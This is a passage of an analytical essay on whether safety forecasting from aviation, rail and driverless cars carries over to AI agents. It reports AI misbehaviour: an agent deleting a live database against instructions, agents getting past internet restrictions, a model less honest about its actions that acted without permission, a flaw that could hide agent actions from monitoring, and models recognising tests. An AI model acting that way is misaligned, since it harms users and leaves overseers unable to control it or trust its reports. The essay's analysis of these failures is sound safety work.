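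The test and deployment questions came from the same source, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Real users change their behaviour, and attackers look for whatever the test missed. Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts for unseen questions, but they had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a test set and a deployment set. Almost every deployment question therefore had a near-copy in the test set, which made the forecasts easier.

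Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages marked as toxic in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test messages, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

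Schwarzer and Niekum trace these errors to the shape of the tail. The straight line assumes a shape of zero in the generalised Pareto formula, so its forecast is too low when the true tail is heavier. It also fails when deployment contains a rare kind of message that the test lacks. If one message in 100 million causes a failure, a test of a million messages has a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. On some other measures, such as the length of the reply, the forecasts tended to be too high because the scores approached a natural maximum.

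They propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, they told a small model to keep a password secret and trained it so that its worst leak could be forecast more accurately. The forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and leaks became much less likely. Their first attempt on toxic messages also seemed to improve the forecasts, but it ruined the models, which then answered most ordinary questions with rows of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

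## Whether the record of older machines carries over to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. Because it acts as well as writes, its mistakes can do direct damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant made by Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

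Downer credits aviation's accurate safety forecasts to designs that change slowly, long service by similar aircraft and thorough accident investigations. Airliners also do a bounded task. To the extent that AI agents lack these conditions, the record of airliners gives little reason to expect agents to become as safe or as predictable.

### A bounded task

Testers cannot list the situations an AI agent will meet, because an agent with a browser and a command line can attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer. An airline, by contrast, decides in advance on which routes and in what weather its aircraft may fly. An agent's success at one kind of work is also a poor guide to how it will do at another. METR, a research organisation that tests agents, expects the length of task they can manage to vary by several powers of ten across economically valuable work (METR's *Task-Completion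 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of agents' attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and noticed that agents still struggled in messy settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

Developers can narrow the task, for example by letting a customer service agent only look up bookings, change them and pay refunds. But software has to enforce such limits, and a capable agent, unlike an airliner, may find a way around them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI got past restrictions on their internet access more than once. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and also monitors them in most settings, because it no longer trusts isolation alone.

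### A stable design

Airbus's fourth generation of airliners dates from 1988. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to its measurements, about one every two months. A new version may differ from the last in its training data, training methods and tools, so it is hard to know how much of the old version's record still applies.

A new version can also behave worse. In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission. OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release, but it would have been wrong to assume that the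 new version was about as safe as the old one, as Downer thinks aviation regulators do with updated designs.

### Many comparable hours

Agents could meet this condition faster than any aircraft, because one model can work for millions of people at once. If a version completed ten million similar tasks in two months without a serious accident, the rule of three would put its accident rate below one per 3.3 million tasks. But this estimate requires someone to count the tasks and detect the accidents. OpenAI has published reports on individual cases of misbehaviour but warns that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* in Hürriyet Daily News.

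Tests of AI agents provide much less experience. METR runs each model about 1,000 times, with six attempts at each task. Even if every run were independent, 1,000 runs without a serious accident would show only that the accident rate is probably below three per 1,000 runs.

The tests also have to resemble real work. After failures led OpenAI to pause internal use of a new long-running model, it wrote in July 2026 that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of task that a model performs in service. It built new tests from the observed failures and found that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This resembles reliability growth in older software, although a model that is replaced often has less time to benefit.

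### Openly investigated failures

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. An incident can qualify without causing harm, so the reports could supply the near misses needed for precursor analysis. But the six cases were not a complete list, and the company has acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

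In a pilot review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes. Huijts (2026), in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, argues that some incidents may fall outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before release.

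Even a perfect system of investigation provides lessons only after accidents happen. Semafor's *View* compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe. The columnist acknowledges the main objection to this comparison, that people could not safely learn by trial and error if AI could one day become powerful enough to escape human control.

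### How success falls with task length

METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, and agents usually finish several times faster. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the same model's 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

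Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for such gaps. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that the task contains. This chance is called the hazard rate. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

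S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

To find the horizon for a required success rate p, we set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about five hours and 99 per cent of tasks lasting about 14 minutes.

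An AI agent's 80 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. The constant-hazard model predicts that this horizon will be about three times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. For Mythos Preview, it is at least five times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard model because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

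S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if it is below 1, the hazard seems to fall as the task goes on. Ord reports values of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. METR uses a third formula, the log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The table compares the three for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. We set β to about 0.84 so that the log-logistic curve also passes through the 80 per cent horizon reported for Mythos Preview.

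| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 seconds | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 16 seconds |

The curves match at 50 per cent but differ by a factor of about 17 at 99 per cent. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99 per cent horizon was one twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve's, and Ord concluded that the data were not enough to tell which curve was right. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even a 99 per cent success rate means one failure in 100, which is extremely high by the standards of aviation.

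It is also uncertain whether agents really become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest 16 hours. The average success rate is then 73 per cent on one-hour tasks and 45 per cent on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the one-hour figure would predict only 28 per cent on four-hour tasks. The hazard therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

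Zhao uses repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within tasks, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls, two successes in a row on the shorter task should be less common than one success on the longer task. Zhao found no model in METR's data that clearly fit this second pattern. For five leading models in an older set of data, repeated success was more common than it would be under a constant hazard, which suggests that the hazard rises.

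A rising hazard could mean that mistakes compound, or that long tasks are harder for agents than one would expect from the human completion times. Zhao's result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The result is a good reason to doubt that hazards fall, but weaker evidence that they rise.

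None of these curves measures safety, because an agent can fail harmlessly by giving up on a difficult task, or complete the task but delete someone's files along the way.

### Whether reliability rises as fast as capability

In METR's original study, the length of task that agents could complete half the time doubled every 207 days, and the length they could complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every 204 days. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, each doubling also roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks.

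Rabanser and colleagues reached a less encouraging result by measuring reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA tasks require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were in their answers.

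One of their scores measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low for all the models. This matters to anyone who uses an agent repeatedly, because one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

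Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA, perhaps because structured tasks offer fewer ways to fail. Most agents still performed well when a tool stopped working, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, so a user would not know which ones to check.

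The safety results were more favourable. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But another language model classified the violations, and 26 tasks are far too few to measure how often rare accidents happen.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every task every time gets the highest consistency score. A score can therefore stay flat while failures fall sharply. On tasks of a fixed length, reliability seems to have kept pace with capability. But agents' consistency and their ability to recognise likely failures, which both matter for unsupervised work, have lagged behind.

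As agents improve, users also tend to give them harder tasks, so the failure rate users experience may not fall. METR's tests of an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, show what can happen near the limit of an agent's ability. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

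### Predicting an agent more capable than its forecaster

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of an agent more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that a person who could predict every action could also choose the same actions and would therefore be as intelligent as the agent, which contradicts the starting assumption. He accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

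This argument does not rule out predicting an agent's dangerous actions, even if no one can predict all of its actions. Engineers could also predict many of an agent's actions by running an identical copy in the same situation, even if they could not work those actions out themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related point in 2008 with the example of chess. A weak player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can confidently predict that the champion will win. The Elo rating system even puts a number on this. If one side's rating is d points higher, its expected share of the points is

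1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess program rated 800 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of about 99 per cent, and we can calculate this without predicting any of its moves.

But chess makes such forecasts unusually easy. The program has a known goal, can only make legal moves, and gets its rating from many games played under the same rules. An agent's developers may not know exactly what goal it has learned to pursue. If it has learned to get high scores rather than do honest work, greater skill may make cheating more likely. We can also expect an agent to finish its task, as we expect the champion to win, without knowing what side effects it will cause.

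Yampolskiy's argument therefore does not establish a minimum accident rate for agents. It is a reason to design limits that work whatever the agent decides to do, such as withholding a database password, rather than rely on anticipating its plans.

### Tests that a model recognises

An aircraft engine reacts to a bird strike the same way in a test as in flight. Older machines have behaved differently under test, but only when people designed them to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as humans did.

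If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result supports a weaker claim. Suppose that it recognises a fraction r of the tests and never misbehaves on those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about ordinary use, so after n tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

3 / ((1 − r) · n)

With 3,000 clean tests and r = 0, the limit is one failure per 1,000 tasks. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the limit rises to one per 100, and if it recognises 99 per cent, to one per 10. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests provides evidence about how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

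Testers would also have to know r. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but it may also detect a test without writing so. Tests for dangerous behaviour may be especially easy to detect, because they often give the model an unusual opportunity to misbehave. Tests built from records of real work are harder to detect, but the most dangerous situations may never have occurred in real work.

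### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. They rest on three kinds of protection:

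- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up training tasks and penalise models that cheat, so that training does not reward cheating.
- **Containment.** Developers should isolate models from the outside world and use other models to search for ways out.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect dangerous actions, alert a person and automatically pause the model.

The guidelines also recommend measuring how often models detect that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

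OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic had earlier judged that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but said a safety case should still, ideally, put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

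Calculating that upper limit would require knowing how often the protections fail together. Suppose each of the three fails to stop one dangerous action in 100. If they failed independently, one action in a million would get past all of them. But if 5 per cent of each protection's failures had a cause that defeated all three, about one in 2,000 would get past, according to the beta-factor model. Unlike a flood at a plant, a capable model trying to escape could look for such a cause, so the true share could be much higher.

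The September guidelines also don't cover the use of models after training, whether by the company or its customers. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI itself still decides whether the evidence is good enough, with oversight from a committee of its parent foundation's board. An aircraft manufacturer also assembles the evidence for its own design, but a separate regulator decides whether to approve it.

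## What further safety gains would require

A regulator can judge a system independently only if it has evidence that the maker did not select. In aviation, much of this evidence comes from accident investigations. Stoop (2017) emphasises in *How did aviation become so safe, and beyond?* that investigators work separately from the courts, so they can look for causes without assigning blame. They are also meant to be independent of the state, whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident. The European Union adopted a directive on accident investigation in 1994 and another on mandatory incident reporting in 2003.

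Reporting helps an industry avoid repeating accidents. For driverless cars, the most obvious gap in reporting is mileage, which most of Waymo's competitors do not publish. Publishing it should cost little, because the cars already record it. The main objection is commercial secrecy.

Publicity can also make people report less honestly. Amalberti and colleagues describe how hospital staff in Florida reported fewer adverse events after a constitutional amendment gave the public access to hospitals' quality records. A sensible compromise would be to publish crashes and mileage, which are hard to hide, and keep near-miss reports confidential. Reporting also takes work. In 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railways, dropped some forms that railways said they rarely used. Two unions objected that the agency's safety data could become less accurate.

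### Narrower domains, safer roads and slower change

A company can avoid some dangers by not operating where they occur. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Choosing safer roads could therefore cut a fleet's death rate by up to 80 per cent without improving the cars.

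The drawback is that people will still use ordinary cars for most of the trips the fleet refuses. Suppose that a tenth of all driving takes place on roads with only 3 per cent of the deaths. Even a perfect car restricted to those roads could prevent no more than 3 per cent of road deaths. Widening the domain carefully also takes time. According to Changing Lanes' *Contra Pueyo on Robotaxis*, Waymo began testing without safety drivers in Phoenix in 2017 and took about six years to expand to parts of San Francisco.

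Changing the road helps human drivers as well. Persaud and colleagues found in 2001 that converting American junctions to roundabouts cut injury crashes by about three quarters, because roundabouts slow traffic and remove most right-angle collisions. Separate lanes for driverless cars would go further and prevent many of the crashes that other drivers cause, which make up most of Waymo's remaining crashes. But cities would have to buy land or take space from other road users, and a car confined to its own lanes would lose much of its advantage over a train.

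Changing a design slowly keeps a system's past record relevant, as Downer argues for airliners, but it can also delay repairs. American railways must ask the Federal Railroad Administration before making certain changes to approved train-control systems. The agency revised this process in *Positive Train Control Systems* because railways intended to keep improving the technology. Waymo, by contrast, installed its construction-zone repair in every driverless car within 13 days. A regulator could allow quick repairs but require a longer review for new features.

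Stoop would disagree with a general policy of slow change, because he thinks aviation needs disruptive new technology to bring its accident rate well below one in 10 million. The two positions conflict less if manufacturers first use a new technology where its failure would do little harm. Airliner makers, for example, waited for military experience with fly-by-wire controls before adopting them.

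### The five barriers and their price

Amalberti argues that further safety gains require people to give something up. The table lists the five barriers that he and his colleagues identified in 2005.

| Barrier | What people have to give up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited performance | Attempting a job whatever the risk | Pilots may not fly outside set limits on weather and equipment, even if they could cope |
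| Professional autonomy | Individual discretion | Nuclear operators lost much of theirs after Three Mile Island |
| The craftsman's mindset | A personal reputation and style of work | Patients accept whichever anaesthetist is on duty |
| Self-protection | Adding safety measures that mainly shield one group from blame | After the French HIV scandal, new controls made blood donation slower and harder |
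| Accumulated rules | The habit of adding rules and never removing any | France revised its hospital fire regulations five times in eight years, with little data on whether they reduced fires |

To cross the fourth barrier, senior managers have to weigh how each measure affects the whole organisation, and to cross the fifth, they have to remove rules that do no good.

Airlines overcome the first barrier by delaying, diverting and cancelling flights, and passengers accept this. Amalberti and colleagues doubt that patients would accept similar limits on their treatment. A surgeon who refused every dangerous operation would have an excellent record, but some of the rejected patients would die of their diseases. Amalberti and colleagues therefore suggest two tiers of medicine. Stable work such as blood transfusion and radiotherapy would follow strict procedures and aim to be as safe as airlines,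 while intensive care and surgical wards would rely more on expert judgement and accept a higher risk.

Refusing dangerous work reduces output, but doing the same work more reliably may increase it. American nuclear plants, for example, reportedly made more money after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island, because they had fewer outages and shutdowns.

Automation also shifts the burden of safety limits from professionals to passengers. Makers can impose strict limits on a driverless car without persuading a driver to accept them or give up professional status, but passengers then face slower journeys or refused trips. The effect of automation on safety can also be hard to predict. In 2005, Amalberti and colleagues described flight envelope protection as an important cause of several recent accidents and near misses, because crews misunderstood its logic. In Airbus's later figures,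 aircraft with this protection have almost no fatal loss-of-control accidents, which suggests that the benefit was much larger than the harm.

### Studying success or controlling hazards

In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Erik Hollnagel proposes a way to improve safety without adding constraints. He argues that organisations study the rare operation that goes wrong and ignore the thousands that go right. In his view, both outcomes result from people adjusting their work to fit the conditions, so organisations should learn how these adjustments usually succeed and make success more likely. If this works, it could strengthen what Amalberti calls managed safety, and an industry would still have operations to learn from when accidents became rare.

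The flight before the Lion Air crash supports part of this argument. Its crew found a way to survive the fault that killed everyone on board the next day, and properly studying how they did it might have prevented the crash. But their flight was a near miss, which a good reporting system should have caught anyway, so it provides little evidence about Hollnagel's broader proposal to study uneventful work. His supporters have mostly offered case studies and theoretical arguments, which cannot show whether organisations that adopt his approach have fewer serious accidents. Better data may come from rules like the FRA's, which now require railways to report twice a year on how train control has improved safety as well as on its failures.

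Leveson calls Hollnagel's approach "a giant step backward". She argues that the conventional safety engineering he attacks hardly exists, and that his books give almost no examples or citations to show otherwise. Her main practical objection is that he expects too much of operators, when designers should build flexibility and resilience into the whole system.

Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the hazards, work out what must always be true to prevent them, and decide which devices, people and organisations will enforce each requirement. They then ask how this control could fail even if every part works as designed. For the 737 MAX, for example, engineers would start by requiring that the aircraft not push its own nose down in normal flight. They would then ask what MCAS would do with a false sensor reading, how the pilots would recognise the problem,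 and who would check Boeing's assumption that the pilots could recognise it.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson discusses, is some of the best evidence that this kind of discipline works. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. After the last loss, it began to require documented proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine met strict standards. It has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since. The change is too large to be chance, though better submarines and training may explain part of it. SUBSAFE also concentrates on a few well-understood hazards, so the approach may not work as well for a car in city traffic.

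Published comparisons have also found that Leveson's method reveals hazards that fault trees miss. Finding more hazards helps designers, but it does not show that the method reduces accidents. Her approach has stronger evidence than Hollnagel's, though he is right that successful recoveries are worth studying.

### The rising cost of Positive Train Control

A backup that works differently from what it protects is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Positive Train Control (PTC), for example, backs up a human driver with an automatic system that tracks the train's position and speed. It brakes if the train goes too fast, enters an occupied section of track or a work zone, or approaches a switch set the wrong way.

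Congress required PTC on many American lines in 2008, a month after a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had probably missed a red signal while texting. But a backup protects only against the failures it was designed to prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* describes an older system on a New York commuter line that kept trains apart but did not enforce the speed limit when the track ahead was clear. In 2013 a train there entered a 30 mph curve at about 82 mph and derailed, killing four passengers.

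*Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, gives the regulator's estimates for the first 20 years. A discount rate gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones.

| | At a 3% discount rate | At a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Benefits | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | $20 | $22 |

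Congress would have had to value the benefits of PTC about twenty times as highly as the FRA did to justify it on these figures. In 2012 the FRA relaxed the rule, partly by exempting lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. GAO reports that the change was expected to save $818 million over 20 years at the 3 per cent discount rate, which is more than the total benefit the FRA had expected from the original rule.

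Earlier estimates had been much more favourable. An analysis described by Resor, Smith and Patel put the cost at $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion for 99,000 miles of line ($23,000 to $44,000 per mile). According to BLET, a train drivers' union, the regulator later expected railways to spend $5.5 billion on 69,000 miles (about $80,000 per mile), plus $820 million a year for upkeep. By 2018 the Congressional Research Service was quoting $14 billion for about 60,000 miles (more than $230,000 per mile), though this may include costs the others left out.

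The expected benefits also shrank. The early analysis predicted gains of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, largely because trains would run more efficiently. A more advanced form of train control can fit more trains on a line and save fuel, but in 2018 no American railway was installing it, partly because of the extra cost and partly because the legal deadline left too little time.

Railways finished installing PTC on all 57,536 required miles in December 2020, five years after the original deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control* (2021) puts federal support at about $3.4 billion. In GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024), 17 commuter railways estimated that running and maintaining PTC used from less than 1 per cent to 12 per cent of their operating budgets, and 15 of them expected the cost to rise.

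American accident investigators believe that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018. But the accidents it prevents cause only a small share of rail deaths. Of the 7,695 people killed in the decade to February 2016, 58 per cent were trespassing on the tracks and 37 per cent died at level crossings. Only 75 were passengers. Fences, bridges and crossing sensors might therefore have saved more lives for the same money.

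The accident figures since 2008 are not enough to determine how much positive train control (PTC) has helped. Trains magazine reports that collisions fell from 192 in 2008 to 86 in 2018, and deaths in accidents away from crossings fell from 27 to eight. But only four railways said they had fully installed PTC by the end of 2018, so much of the fall in collisions must have had other causes. The fall in deaths is mainly due to the choice of 2008 as the starting year, because the Chatsworth collision alone killed 25 people that year.

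### How much safety is enough

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1949 Court of Appeal ruling established that an employer may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a measure would prevent £1 million of harm, the employer must usually adopt it even if it costs somewhat more than £1 million, but not if it costs £100 million. The law sets no exact ratio, but a factor of ten is high in British practice. PTC cost about twenty times as much as the harm it was expected to prevent, so the law probably would not have required it.

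The principle's requirements change over time. As a safety measure becomes cheaper, employers may have to adopt it even if their accident rate is already low. But as the remaining risk shrinks, each new measure prevents less harm, and eventually further measures are not worth their cost. An industry can therefore choose to stop getting safer long before it reaches any technical limit.

People judge risk by more than cost and expected harm. Amalberti and colleagues observe that many deaths in one accident count for more in public debate than the same number of separate deaths. This may explain why Congress required PTC after Chatsworth but did not spend as much on crossings.

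Surveys suggest people also demand more of machines than of human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about five and a half times as safe by that measure, which meets the first standard but is far below the second.

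A hundredfold improvement may also be impossible for one company alone. Human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, so a hundredfold improvement would allow Waymo about ten. Its cars were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, and someone else probably hit the Waymo in nearly all of them. However, survey answers may not predict behaviour, and many people already pay to ride in these cars.

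### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

RAND, an American research institute, has made the best-known case against demanding so much. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users must supply the assumptions, including how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much more people travel.

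RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that introducing autonomous cars early saved more lives than waiting in most of 500 scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. In one example, the cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They become 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of driving after 40 years. In the other example, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars account for 80 per cent of driving after 30 years.

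We can closely reproduce both results by assuming that use and safety grow linearly and that there would be 53,000 road deaths a year without driverless cars. The same calculation gives rough results for other assumptions.

| Scenario | Deaths avoided by 2070 |
|---|---|
| RAND: on sale in 2020, 10% safer at first | 1.1 million |
| RAND: on sale in 2040, 90% safer | 580,000 |
| Our estimate: on sale in 2035, 90% safer | 760,000 |
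| Our estimate: the same, but adoption takes 20 years instead of 30 | 950,000 |
| Our estimate: on sale in 2020, banned in 2025, back in 2045 and 90% safer | 400,000 |

In our version of the early scenario, only about 7 per cent of the lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, because early introduction has put more very safe cars on the road by then. The case for early introduction therefore depends heavily on slow adoption. If people switched quickly once the cars were very safe, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

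It also depends on how the cars learn. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster the more they drive, so keeping them off the market delays improvement. Waymo's experience only partly supports this. Its cars have improved by driving on public roads, but they have driven only 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Cars can evidently become much safer than human drivers on some city streets without mass sales, though learning to drive everywhere may take far more miles.

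The last row of the table represents Kalra's own objection that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. Barkenbus (2018) likewise warned against imposing a technical solution on a sceptical public. On our figures, early introduction would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a ban exceeded about 75 per cent. Compared with waiting until 2035, the break-even chance is about 50 per cent. Both calculations assume that waiting would remove the danger of a backlash. Kalra concluded that the best policy probably lay between the two extremes.

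A regulator would also struggle to enforce a rule that cars must be 10 per cent safer. Showing a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take more than 40 billion miles of driving, by the method of Kalra's earlier work with Paddock. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the research.

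Koopman and Widen object that total deaths are too narrow a measure. They quote another researcher's example of a driverless car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians bear a new risk for other people's benefit. Introducing driverless cars early could similarly expose today's road users to more danger so that future ones would be safer. This objection is weaker against cars that are already 10 per cent safer than human drivers, provided that no group faces a higher risk than before.

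They also warn that a driverless car's safety gain may come from something other than its driverless software. Suppose that automatic emergency braking cuts a car's crash rate by 30 per cent, and that the driverless software then raises it by 20 per cent. The crash rate is now 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times the original, so the company can claim a 16 per cent improvement, but a person driving the same car with the same brakes would have a rate of only 0.7 times the original. For a buyer choosing between the two, the fair comparison is with a human driving an equally well-equipped car.
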